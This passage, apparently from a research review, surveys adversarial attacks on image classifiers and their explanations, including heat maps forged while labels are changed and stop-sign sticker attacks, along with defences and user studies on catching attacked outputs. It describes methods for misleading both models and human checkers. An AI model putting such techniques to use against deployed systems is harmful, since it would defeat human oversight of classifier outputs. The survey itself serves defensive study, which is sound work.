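The noise results are encouraging about accidental disturbances, but they are weak evidence about deliberate attacks, which are a much harder test. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a label's score backwards through the network, reached 0.91 in the noise test even without smoothing. Yet it was also one of the six methods whose maps the 2019 team had replaced at will, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

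### Penalising changes in attributions

Developers can also target the explanation directly, by adding a term to the training objective that grows when the attributions of an image and its altered copy differ. Write $L$ for the usual error, $D$ for the distance between two explanations and $\lambda$ for the weight of the penalty. A simple version minimises

$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\,D\big(E(x),\,E(x+d)\big).$$

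The methods differ mainly in how they choose $d$. CRC uses random changes, ATEX uses changes at right angles to the gradient, and others use the most damaging changes the developer can find.

A model can avoid this penalty without becoming more trustworthy. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, point out that a model that produced the same heat map for every image would incur no penalty. They prevent this by also penalising departures from the explanations the model gave before the extra training. This keeps the maps varied, but it also preserves any flaws in the original ones.

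The penalty also conflicts with attack detection, because it favours explanations that stay the same under attack, while a defender hoping to notice a wrong label would want the explanation to change with the label. Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, a survey of attacks on explanations, similarly warn that the kinds of robustness needed against attackers with different aims may conflict.

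### Combining several explanation methods

A defender could average heat maps from several explanation methods, since an attacker who distorts one map may leave the others intact. If only one of four maps is distorted, the average changes by a quarter as much as that map does. Dombrowski and colleagues cite work by Laura Rieger and Lars Kai Hansen in which combining methods often made explanations more robust. Hahnemann and colleagues count at least 150 explanation methods and note that a defender could pick among them at random, so that the attacker wouldn't know which one was in use.

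Averaging the maps from several explanation methods is worth trying, but there is little evidence for it. Many of the methods rely on the same gradients, so their maps may well shift together. An attacker who knows which maps are averaged can take all of them into account. Keeping the choice secret may not help, because secrecy has often failed to protect other defences.

### Ordinary adversarial training

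Hahnemann and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training, which does not take explanations into account, protected them very well, usually better than methods designed to do so.

The experiments started with three copies of a small network that labelled about 92 percent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The team hardened these with three standard versions of adversarial training, four versions that also attack the explanation during training, and the two penalty methods, ATEX and CRC. All the explanations were Grad-CAM heat maps. The attackers had full knowledge of each model and could change each colour value by up to eight steps. The team tuned the attacks afresh for every hardened model.

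Some attackers tried to produce a wrong label while preserving the original heat map, and others tried to keep the label but replace the heat map with a picture of a square. Seven people judged which sample maps resembled the square closely enough to count as forged, and the team used their answers to set its threshold.

| Model | Clean images labelled correctly | Labelled correctly when the attacker preserves the heat map | Heat maps forged when the attacker keeps the label |
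|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Adversarial training (PGD-AT) | 76.1% | 35.0% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 79.8% | 31.2% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training (MART) | 74.6% | 38.0% | 0.1% |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 2.6% | 30.8% |
| CRC | 77.2% | 1.3% | 38.4% |

The top row shows that the undefended models got every attacked image wrong, while the heat maps had an average correlation of 0.997 with the originals. Such attacks would be hard to spot by looking at heat maps. Requiring the attacker to keep the explanation inside $S$ gave these models no protection.

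Adversarial training almost eliminated forged heat maps, but the hardened models still mislabelled 62 to 69 percent of the images when the attacker preserved the map. They mislabelled 51 to 59 percent when the attacker ignored the map, but this lower rate overstates their robustness, because that attacker could have used the map-preserving changes too. There is no sign that preserving the map made the attack harder.

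Hahnemann and colleagues report that the defences reduced accuracy on clean images by 5 to 22 percentage points. The three ordinary versions of adversarial training reduced it by 12 to 17 points, but they took only about a minute and a half for each pass through the training images, compared with about ten minutes for the versions that also attack the explanation.

The study used only one set of tiny photographs, one small network and one explanation method. Hahnemann and colleagues chose this scale to limit the computing required. They expect the findings to hold for larger models, but haven't tested that. Their attackers changed pixels slightly and accepted any wrong label, so the results may not apply to attacks that use stickers or aim for one particular label. The comparison may also be unfair to ATEX and CRC, because it ran them with settings from earlier work on other explanation methods.

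The study also doesn't explain why adversarial training works so well here. The training may make the model's scores change more gradually around each image, which would steady the explanations too, but the study didn't examine this.

### What a hardened explanation adds

Noppel and Wressnegger write that explanation methods could become an effective tool against attacks if attackers could not mislead them. Steady explanations seem necessary for such a defence, but not sufficient. Hahnemann and colleagues trained one model to resist forged heat maps, and it still classified 88.1 percent of clean images correctly. When attackers tried to produce both a wrong label and a square heat map, they got the square on only 0.1 percent of images but the wrong label on 97 percent.

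Adversarial training avoids that failure by protecting the labels as well, which leaves fewer errors for an explanation to help catch. Out of 100 attacked images, the PGD-AT model in the table labels 35 correctly without anyone looking at a heat map. The explanation would add protection only if it helped people pick out some of the other 65. Hahnemann and colleagues didn't test whether it could, but the heat maps of attacked images still had an average correlation of 0.88 with the originals, so a person would often see much the same map.

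A defender who must harden a model to get reliable explanations has therefore already accepted lower accuracy and more computing time, and already has most of the protection that hardening provides. Hardening is more useful to people who depend on the reasons themselves, such as a loan applicant deciding what to change or an engineer working out why a machine is likely to fail. A forged reason harms them even when the output is right, and adversarial training made such forgeries rare.

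## Whether models with human-like reasons are harder to fool

In the experiments by Hahnemann and colleagues, adversarial training made the heat maps more stable, even though the training didn't take explanations into account. Robust models also tend to have saliency maps that make more sense to people. If having human-like reasons also makes models more robust, developers could protect a model by getting it to rely on cues that people use, such as the shape and colour of a stop sign. The evidence that robustness improves explanations is stronger than the evidence for the reverse.

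### Penalising input gradients

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, suspected that speckled saliency maps and vulnerability to attack have a common cause. If a model's output depends strongly on background pixels, those pixels clutter the map and also give an attacker something to exploit. Methods such as SmoothGrad tidy the map, but may hide this weakness without removing it. Ross and Doshi-Velez instead trained the model itself to have small gradients, by minimising

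$$L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_x L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

The added term grows with how fast the model's error changes as the pixels change, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Harris Drucker and Yann Le Cun proposed the idea in 1992 and called it double backpropagation.

Small gradients alone don't protect a model. Halving every weight in the 100-feature classifier would halve its gradient but also move the stop sign's score from −0.4 to −0.2. The attack would then raise the score by 0.5 instead of 1.0, which is still enough to change the label. The usual error term discourages shrinking the weights this way, because the error is lower when the correct label scores well above the others.

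Ross and Doshi-Velez trained a small network on each of three sets of images of digits or letters. They compared the penalty with adversarial training, distillation (an older defence that trains a model on its own earlier outputs) and no defence. The penalised models were generally the best at resisting strong attacks designed to fool the other models. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better against attacks no stronger than those used in training.

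However, Ross and Doshi-Velez admit that the penalised models "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks". Adversarial examples made for a penalised model fooled all the other models, including one that combined the penalty with adversarial training. An attacker without access to the target could therefore train a penalised substitute, make adversarial examples for it, and use them against the target. The accuracy tests used only single-step attacks, which are weaker than iterative ones.

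They then asked 11 people to label attacked digits without seeing the originals. Every image had fooled the model it was made for. The table shows how often people also chose the attacker's label, and how often they found the model's mistake reasonable. A mistake counted as reasonable if the person either considered the attacker's label plausible or couldn't recognise the digit.

| Model attacked | MNIST: people fooled | MNIST: mistake reasonable | House numbers: people fooled | House numbers: mistake reasonable |
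|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2.0% | 26.0% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| Distillation | 0.0% | 23.5% | 1.7% | 25.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 41.8% | 46.3% | 81.5% |

People seem to have found the penalised models' mistakes easier to understand, which suggests that attackers had to change the digits in more meaningful ways. But the study was small and left out adversarially trained models. Penalised and undefended models differed in how often people found their mistakes unreasonable, but the differences were not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07 and 0.08). A person can spot an attack more easily if it visibly changes the digit, but checking by eye doesn't help if the change fools the person too.

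### Clearer saliency maps from robust training

Ross and Doshi-Velez thought that adversarial training made gradients only slightly easier to interpret. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues found a much larger effect, perhaps because they trained on stronger, iterative attacks. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and some animal classes from ImageNet. The gradients of ordinary models looked like noise, while those of the robust models followed edges and other features that people notice. The evidence is a set of example pictures, and they call these experiments "only exploratory".

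An artificial dataset in the same paper suggests a reason for the link. One feature matches the correct label 95 percent of the time, and many others are each very weakly correlated with it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of +0.03 for one label and −0.03 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses this average is right about 99.9 percent of the time.

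An attacker who shifts every faint feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label reverses all the hints, and the classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.1 percent. A classifier that uses only the strong feature stays 95 percent accurate, because that feature's value is +1 or −1 and a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. Its saliency map would also be much easier to read, with one feature highlighted instead of 10,000. Tsipras and colleagues prove that on data like these, any classifier with at least 99 percent ordinary accuracy has at most 19 percent robust accuracy.

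If photographs are like this, a model that ignores the cues people can't see must give up some accuracy. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) disputes that this loss is unavoidable. It found no near-identical images with different labels in the test sets it examined, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on them. On this view, the loss comes from the limits of current training methods.

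Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, replaced the visual comparison with a number. If $g$ is the gradient of the score for the model's chosen label, the alignment between an image $x$ and its saliency map is

$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|x\cdot g|}{\lVert g\rVert}.$$

Alignment is high when the map resembles the image. For a linear classifier with two labels and no constant term, alignment equals the distance from $x$ to the nearest input with the other label, so a more robust classifier of this kind must have better-aligned maps.

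The 100-feature classifier has an alignment of 0.4 out of 10 on the original stop sign, so its map hardly resembles the picture and a small change is enough to fool it. After the attack the alignment is 0.6, so the map fits the mislabelled picture slightly better than it fitted the original. A defender therefore couldn't use alignment to tell which output was wrong.

To test the link in deep networks, Etmann and colleagues trained 16 models on MNIST and seven on ImageNet with the same gradient penalty at different strengths. They measured robustness with several gradient-based attacks, including iterative ones. On ImageNet, models with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment. On MNIST, alignment rose with robustness at first, then levelled off.

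For individual images, robustness and alignment were closely correlated on MNIST but not visibly correlated on ImageNet. A clear saliency map for one photograph therefore did not indicate that the photograph was hard to attack, even though the more robust models had better-aligned maps on average. Etmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the ImageNet networks being much less linear. They also warn that alignment is an imperfect measure of interpretability. In MNIST, for example, a model may use the absence of ink as evidence, but black pixels have a value of zero and add nothing to $x\cdot g$.

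Other ways of making models robust have a similar effect. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found human-like gradients in models made robust by randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image. But human-like gradients don't require much robustness. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) found them in models trained against very weak attacks. These models were about as accurate as ordinary ones on unaltered images but were not highly robust, so a developer who judged their security by their saliency maps would overestimate it.

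A recent theory suggests that some of the improvement in saliency maps comes from how researchers limit the attacker. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, study attackers who can change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$. For a small $\varepsilon$, such an attacker can change the score by about

$$\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_1=\varepsilon\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right| .$$

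A gradient of 0.1 on each of 100 pixels has the same Euclidean length as a gradient of 1 on a single pixel, but its entries sum to 10 rather than 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon=0.1$ can move the score by 1.0 in the first case and by only 0.1 in the second. Adversarial training therefore favours gradients that are zero for most pixels, which produces a cleaner map.

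Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer networks, as the amount of data and the number of neurons grow and the permitted attack shrinks. Their proof explains why the map highlights few pixels, but it doesn't show that a person would use the same pixels. A map might therefore look tidier without the model's reasons becoming more human-like.

### Whether clearer maps make a model robust

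The best evidence for the reverse direction, that human-like gradients make models more robust, comes from *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (2022). Ganz, Kawar and Elad trained classifiers directly to have human-like gradients and found that this made them significantly more robust, and more so the closer the alignment. The method also improved existing forms of adversarial training. *On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used saliency maps during training to imitate adversarial training, and reported larger gains with finer maps.

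These results suggest that training for better explanations can help. They don't establish that human-like reasons make the models harder to fool, because the training may change other things as well. Etmann and colleagues anticipated this problem when they proposed a penalty for poor alignment. Their penalty also shrinks the gradients, so any gain in robustness might come from the smaller gradients.

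Some other studies are even harder to interpret. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (2026) uses LIME to find misleading features in a trained model, then retrains the model to rely on them less. The retraining also includes adversarial training, which would improve robustness without any explanations. *Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) concludes that its model is robust because it is more interpretable, but one of its measures of interpretability is how large a change an attack needs, so a more robust model scores higher on that measure by definition.

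Simplicity may both make a model's reasons more human-like and make the model harder to fool. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) adjusted a classifier made of simple rules and found that, as its explanations became shorter, it became more robust but less accurate. The link between human-like reasons and robustness may be weaker for data other than images. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that robust features in other kinds of data may not match patterns people recognise, and that adversarial training can then make explanations less faithful.

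Like adversarial training, all these methods may still leave a model open to stickers.

### A duality between explanations and counterexamples

In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) proved an exact link between the two, using a much stricter kind of explanation than a heat map. They define an explanation as a set of feature values, none of them unnecessary, that guarantees the model's output whatever the other features are. A counterexample is a similarly minimal set that guarantees a different output.

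Suppose a classifier outputs "Stop" exactly when a sign is octagonal and red. The only explanation of "Stop" is the pair "octagonal, red". The two minimal counterexamples are "not octagonal" and "not red", and each contradicts the explanation.

The theorem is that every explanation contradicts every counterexample on at least one feature. If an explanation and a counterexample didn't conflict, a single input could match both, and the model would have to give it two different labels.

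This also lets us calculate either list from the other. A set of feature values that contradicts both "not octagonal" and "not red" must include "octagonal" and "red", which gives the explanation. In the other direction, the smallest sets of feature values that contradict the explanation are "not octagonal" and "not red".

An attacker who has every explanation can therefore work out every combination of changes that would suppress the label, and pick the easiest. Each explanation is also a recipe for a fake, because anything red and octagonal will be read as a stop sign. A defender can use the same lists to find the model's weak points and redesign the rule. In the table, the second rule adds the word "STOP" as a cue and requires any two of the three cues:

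| Rule for "Stop" | Explanations | Minimal counterexamples | Cues an attacker must remove from a real sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octagonal and red | Octagonal and red | Not octagonal; not red | One |
| Any two of octagonal, red and "STOP" | Each of the three pairs | Any two cues missing | Two |

The second rule makes a real stop sign harder to hide, but it gives an attacker more ways to make a fake one, such as printing the word "STOP" on a red poster.

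In images, the features are pixels and the attacker wants a small change. The nearest adversarial example comes from taking the counterexample closest to the original image and leaving all other pixels unchanged. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) states the link in terms of the number of features changed. If changing some set of $n$ features can change the output, then some adversarial example changes at most $n$ features, and the reverse also holds.

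*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) extends the duality to changes of limited size. An explanation is then a minimal set of features that, when held fixed, rules out every adversarial example within the limit. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) gives an example with three features, all equal to 1, and a total permitted change of 1. Changing the first feature to 0 or 2 changes the output. If the first feature stays at 1, no permitted change to the other two affects the output, so a defender who could protect only one feature should protect the first.

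Explanations this strict are hard to compute. Ignatiev and colleagues demonstrated the method on networks that distinguished two digits, such as 5 and 6. They made every pixel black or white and allowed changes only within a small patch. For a picture of a 5, the patch had 20 pixels, and each was an explanation on its own, because keeping that one pixel black guaranteed the answer "5". The only counterexample therefore made all 20 white, which changed the answer to "6".

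A full photograph has far more pixels, and the number of explanations can grow exponentially. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) points out that computing explanations from counterexamples is computationally hard in general, although modern software can often do it in practice. This limits defenders more than attackers, because an attacker needs only one counterexample, while a defender who wants a guarantee has to rule out all of them.

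The correct label does not appear in the theorem, so the theorem would hold equally for a classifier that labelled every blue triangular sign "Stop".

### When a counterfactual is an attack

Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples share a mathematical form. Kieran Browne and Ben Swift (2020) ask in *Semantics and Explanation* why counterfactuals count as explanations when adversarial examples seem to explain nothing. They answer that the difference lies in what the changed features mean to people. A loan applicant knows what earning more would involve, but a driver can do nothing with a list of slightly different pixel values.

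Robust training narrows this gap. When Tsipras and colleagues allowed large changes, images altered to fool robust models often looked like real members of another class, while those altered to fool ordinary models looked like noisy copies of the original. The smallest change that fools a robust model is therefore more likely to make sense as a counterfactual. Ross and Doshi-Velez suggest that developers could use attacks on such models as explanations.

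Explaining an output by showing users the smallest change that would alter it also creates a security problem, because attackers search for the same kind of change. If the model isn't robust and the service doesn't restrict its explanations to changes that people can recognise, those explanations may already be adversarial examples.

### Models that have to use stated features

Another approach is to build the model so that it has to base its answer on features people can name. Such a model has two parts. One part, $c$, finds the features in the input, and the other, $h$, uses them to choose the output:

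$$f(x)=h\big(c(x)\big).$$

People can often understand $h$ completely, but $c$, the part that recognises the features, is usually a neural network. An attacker can target $c$, just as they can target the part that recognises features in a model with built-in knowledge about stop signs.

In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola built a model of this kind for text. One network selects a few short passages, and another makes the prediction from those passages alone. The selected text, called a rationale, is faithful in the sense that the second network receives no other input, but it doesn't explain why the first network selected those passages.

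This design could protect against an attacker who adds misleading text, because the selector can leave that text out. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Howard Chen, Jacqueline He and colleagues (2022) tested this on five tasks. The rationale models showed some promise, but did poorly when the selector was sensitive to the position or wording of the added text. Training on passages that people had marked as relevant didn't always help.

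An attacker can therefore fool the model by changing what the selector picks out. For example, if someone adds "The weather was wonderful" to a negative restaurant review and the selector picks out "wonderful", the predictor may classify the review as positive.

Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, tested a model that rates the emotions in film music. The model first estimates seven qualities that musicians can judge, such as melodiousness and dissonance, then combines them with simple weights to rate eight emotions. An iterative attack on the recordings harmed this model much less than it harmed ordinary black-box models. The interpretable model was about as robust as adversarially trained models and took less computation to train.

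This is some of the most direct evidence that interpretable models can be harder to fool. Hoedt and colleagues also included a black-box model with the same structure, so structure alone can't explain the difference. Training data might, because the interpretable model was trained on 5,000 musical excerpts with musicians' ratings as well as the 360 film excerpts, while the black-box models were trained only on the film excerpts. The test set was also small, with only 10 percent of the data. An attacker can still alter a recording so that the network's dissonance estimate is wrong, and the simple weights will then produce a wrong emotion prediction.

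Zahra Chaghazardi, Saber Fallah and Alireza Tamaddoni-Nezhad (2023) applied the approach to stop signs in *Explainable and Trustworthy Traffic Sign Detection for Safe Autonomous Driving*. Their system uses inductive logic programming to learn explicit rules about a sign's shape, colour and text from examples. In their tests, it recognised all the stop signs altered by Eykholt's sticker method and by another attack that disguises its changes as natural wear.

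However, those attacks targeted neural networks, not the rules or the software that supplies the rules with features. An adaptive attacker would target that software, and might use stickers to break up the sign's outline or coloured light to change its apparent colour. Such changes would probably be easier to notice than slight pixel noise, though people might dismiss the stickers as vandalism.

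## Whether people shown explanations catch wrong outputs

When a person does the checking, an explanation protects a system only if it leads that person to reject wrong outputs. Experiments often measure how well people understand the model, usually by asking them to predict its output, or how much they trust it, meaning how willing they are to rely on it. Only some test whether people accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Better understanding, like that of the radiologists in DARPA's programme, does not necessarily improve these decisions, and neither does greater trust.

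### Judging the labels of attacked images

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, directly tested whether people made correct decisions, and used real adversarial examples. In their main experiment, 320 participants with no special expertise each saw 30 pictures with the labels a standard classifier had given them, and judged whether each label was right. About half judged ImageNet pictures, many of everyday objects, and the rest judged photographs of dogs from 120 breeds.

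In both sets, a third of the pictures were ordinary photographs with the right label, a third ordinary photographs with a wrong one, and a third adversarial examples that had fooled the classifier. The participants didn't know that some pictures were adversarial. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 16 steps, twice the most common limit, because saving the pictures as JPEG files undid most weaker attacks.

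Everyone saw the picture, its label, the classifier's confidence score, a short definition of the label and three sample images of it. One group saw nothing else. Each of the other groups also saw one kind of explanation:

- a Grad-CAM heat map;
- a heat map from Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the parts of the picture that give the label its highest score;
- a heat map from a program that marks the most prominent object and takes no account of the classifier;
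- the three training images with the same label that are closest to the picture in the classifier's internal representation.

The prominent-object map is a control. It contains no information about the classifier, so it can't be a faithful explanation. If people do as well with it as with Grad-CAM, they are probably not learning much about the classifier from Grad-CAM.

Two thirds of the pictures were ordinary. If $A$ is a group's accuracy on all the pictures and $O$ its accuracy on the ordinary ones, its accuracy on the adversarial ones is therefore about

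$$3A-2O .$$

For the ImageNet group shown the nearest training images, this calculation gives 75.06 percent of labels judged correctly, and the published figure is 75.07 percent. The table uses the same calculation for the other groups.

| What people saw besides the label | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarial | Dogs, ordinary | Dogs, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 73 | 71 | 58 | 68 |
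| Score and Grad-CAM | 74 | 70 | 58 | 65 |
| Score and Extremal Perturbation | 73 | 75 | 56 | 59 |
| Score and prominent-object map | 72 | 72 | 59 | 67 |
| Score and nearest training images | 77 | 75 | 57 | 58 |

On ImageNet, people caught about 71 percent of the attacks without seeing any explanation. The classifier had got every one of these pictures wrong, so just having a person look at them was a large improvement. The best explanations added about four percentage points, but that gain could easily be chance, since the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points if every answer is treated as independent.

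Across ordinary and adversarial ImageNet pictures, people shown the nearest training images did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM or the prominent-object map. The three kinds of heat map did not differ significantly. The prominent-object map, which did not depend on the classifier, was about as useful as a map based on it, so the faithfulness of a heat map seems to have made little difference to these decisions.

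The nearest images probably worked better because people could compare them with the picture. In one example, the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The nearest images showed lorikeets, which have a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. A heat map often marked the main object whether the label was right or wrong. Nguyen and colleagues also checked three standard scores of how well a heat map picks out the labelled object. All three correlated at most weakly with people's accuracy.

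On the dog photographs, explanations made people worse at catching attacks. They caught about 68 percent with the confidence score alone, but only 58 or 59 percent when they also saw the nearest images or the Extremal Perturbation map. The ten-point drop is almost three times its standard error, so the harm on dogs is better established than the benefit on ImageNet. The heat maps tended to mark a large part of the dog's body rather than a feature that identified the breed. The nearest images often showed a breed that looked almost the same as the right one, such as a Bernese mountain dog next to a Gordon setter.

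A smaller experiment repeated the ImageNet task with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning. On adversarial pictures, the five who used Grad-CAM were right 32 times out of 46 (70 percent), and the six who used nearest images were right 47 times out of 64 (73 percent). The other participants did about as well. Knowing how an explanation method works doesn't seem to have helped much, though the sample was tiny. No expert worked without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped them.

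### Accepting more labels, right or wrong

Overreliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. If an explanation makes people more likely to accept every output, they accept more correct outputs, but overreliance also increases.

Half of the ordinary dog photographs had the right label, so a perfect judge would have accepted half. People shown only the confidence score accepted 67 percent of the labels, and people shown the nearest images accepted 73 percent. The nearest images raised the share of right labels that people accepted from 75 to 80 percent, but lowered the share of wrong labels that they rejected from 42 to 33 percent. On ImageNet, by contrast, the same kind of explanation made people slightly better at both accepting right labels and rejecting wrong ones.

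A tendency to accept does little harm when most labels are right. Suppose a share $w$ of the dog labels is wrong. Adding the nearest images then changes people's accuracy by about

$$4.4\,(1-w)-8.7\,w$$

percentage points. The first term is the gain on right labels and the second is the loss on wrong ones. The total is positive as long as fewer than about a third of the labels are wrong.

Ordinary use would usually meet that condition. Nguyen and colleagues estimated how each group would have done on dog photographs with the normal mix of easy and hard cases and no attacks. People shown the nearest images did best, at 82.9 percent accuracy. A rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence score got 81.1 percent, and people shown the confidence score alone, or a heat map, did worse. But people shown the nearest images would have accepted about 42 of 100 adversarial dog photographs,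 compared with 32 for people who saw only the score. A developer who tested explanations only on ordinary photographs would therefore have chosen one of the two that did worst against attacks.

Results for text are similar. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Gagan Bansal and others found that explanations made people more likely to accept a model's answers in sentiment analysis and question answering, whether or not the answers were correct. Julius Adebayo and others found that people trying to debug a model relied heavily on its labels and paid much less attention to the heat maps. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of user studies of saliency maps, describes a study on faces in which Biessmann and Refiano warn that people who find an explanation easy to use may repeat the AI's errors.

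Explanations have also helped people make decisions. Nguyen and colleagues list earlier experiments in which attributions improved people's accuracy at spotting fake reviews, sorting books into categories and predicting dangerously low oxygen levels during surgery. In their own estimate for ordinary ImageNet photographs, the automatic rule got 80.8 percent right, people with the confidence score got 84.8 percent, and people who also had a heat map got up to 88.8 percent. The evidence doesn't suggest that explanations always cause overreliance, but it does suggest that a benefit on one kind of input may not carry over to another, and an attacker can choose the kind on which explanations do harm.

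### When the explanation supports the attacker's label

*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (Stock and Cisse, 2017) reports that explanations "mitigate" the impact of adversarial examples on users, but its experiment measured something different and does not directly support using explanations as a defence.

They attacked photographs from 20 ImageNet classes, which cut the network's accuracy from 77.31 to 7.96 percent. For each attacked picture, they then asked five crowd workers whether the network's label was "relevant" to it. In one version of the test, workers saw the whole picture, and in the other they saw only the eight patches that LIME ranked as most important for the label.

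Workers agreed with 22.01 percent of the network's predictions when shown whole pictures and 30.80 percent when shown only the patches. Stock and Cisse count this as mitigation because the explanation made the network's mistakes look more reasonable. A defender wants the mistakes to look less reasonable, because each additional agreement means that a person accepted the label the attack produced.

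Some of that agreement was justified. One attack made the network label a jeep "ambulance", and the patches included a red cross that was really in the picture, so the explanation showed why the mistake was understandable. Other labels, such as "torch" and "honeycomb", looked wrong in the whole picture but plausible in the patches, which left out the surroundings that were evidence against the label.

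The workers with patches were in much the same position as Danks's intelligence analyst, who receives the reasons for a label but not the original image. The experiment supports keeping the image in view, but it doesn't show what people would do with the image and the explanation side by side, which is how most tools present them.

### Predicting the model's mistakes

Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) report a more favourable result in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*. Their 160 participants predicted a classifier's answer for each of 89 photographs by choosing between two labels. When the classifier was wrong, the options were the true label and the classifier's label. For example, the options for a photograph of an accordion were "accordion" and the classifier's answer, "breastplate".

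About a third of the photographs were "natural adversarial" images, which are unaltered photographs that people recognise easily but a classifier gets wrong with high confidence. Forty participants saw no explanation, and the other three groups of 40 saw heat maps, example images, or both. A program chose the examples by simulating a learner and selecting training images from which that learner would infer the classifier's answer.

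The results appear as the coefficients of a statistical model. Adding up the coefficients for a given case produces a number $z$, and the chance that a typical participant predicts the classifier's label is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Without an explanation, $z$ is −1.06 for natural adversarial images, which gives a chance of 26 percent. Heat maps add 1.01, which raises the chance to 49 percent. The same calculation fills in the other cases:

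| Photograph | No explanation | Heat maps | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural adversarial, classifier wrong | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |
| Standard, classifier wrong | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Standard, classifier right | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |

People who saw no explanation nearly always assumed that the classifier would label an image as they did, so they were very good at predicting its right answers but worse than a coin toss at predicting its wrong ones. Explanations weakened this assumption. Heat maps helped most, perhaps because they showed the classifier responding to strange parts of the picture. Folke and colleagues say that heat maps helped about four times as much as examples on natural adversarial images, but the difference calculated from the coefficients is a little over twice.

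This is a real gain in understanding, and it fits Turek's report that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong. But guessing between the two options would be right half the time, and people shown heat maps still did no better than that on the natural adversarial images. Every kind of explanation also made people worse at predicting the classifier's answers when those answers were right.

Other studies of understanding have found similarly limited effects. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), saliency maps significantly improved people's predictions of a classifier's output, but people were still right only 60.7 percent of the time. The maps did not change people's stated confidence. In an experiment by Alipour and others, described in the 2024 review, saliency maps helped people predict whether an AI would answer a question about a picture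 correctly, but only when the AI was wrong.

It is also unclear whether explanations are especially good at revealing adversarial mistakes. Folke's results suggest they are, since heat maps helped more with natural adversarial images than with ordinary errors. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (2022) later used a very similar task with 89 images. Its pilot work found no clear difference between the two kinds of mistake, so the main experiment treated them as one category.

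### Why the results differ

Participants in Folke's experiment had to guess the classifier's label, while those in Nguyen's experiment saw the label and had to decide whether it was right. Clues to the label "breastplate" in a heat map give new information to someone who is guessing the label, but not to someone who has already read it. Someone who can see that the picture labelled "breastplate" shows an accordion can reject the label without understanding the classifier. Folke and colleagues call the ability to predict misclassifications an essential prerequisite for effective oversight. That seems right for someone who has to decide in advance when a system needs watching, but not for someone who can compare each output with the picture.

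Nguyen and colleagues think explanations helped on ImageNet and not on dogs because of what people already knew. Most people can recognise an accordion, while few can tell a Gordon setter from a Bernese mountain dog. One of the study's checks supports this only weakly. Before each question, participants were asked whether they already knew the class on the label. On dogs, accuracy differed by roughly two points at most between breeds people said they knew and breeds they didn't. However, people who know a breed's name may not be able to recognise the dog.

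If their interpretation is correct, explanations slightly helped people who could judge the picture for themselves and misled those who couldn't, who needed more help. This is the same pattern as in the argument about the driver and the sign.

None of these experiments involved an adaptive attacker. The attacks used by Nguyen and by Stock and Cisse changed the label but didn't control the explanation, and Folke used photographs that hadn't been attacked. Hahnemann and colleagues showed that an attacker can change an undefended model's label while keeping its heat map almost the same. People would presumably catch fewer attacks if the attacker also controlled the explanation, but these experiments don't show how many fewer.

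### What drivers expect of an attacked car

Experiments on driving have mostly measured what people believe about automated cars, and only a few have tested explanations. In *Drivers’ Understanding of Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving Systems*, Garcia, Mishler and colleagues recruited 205 people through a university and showed them a normal stop sign and one altered with Eykholt's method. The participants rated their agreement with statements about each sign from 1 to 5.

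| Statement | Normal sign | Altered sign |
|---|---|---|
| "I think this image shows a stop sign" | 4.96 | 4.92 |
| Current AI would classify it as a stop sign | 4.50 | 4.15 |

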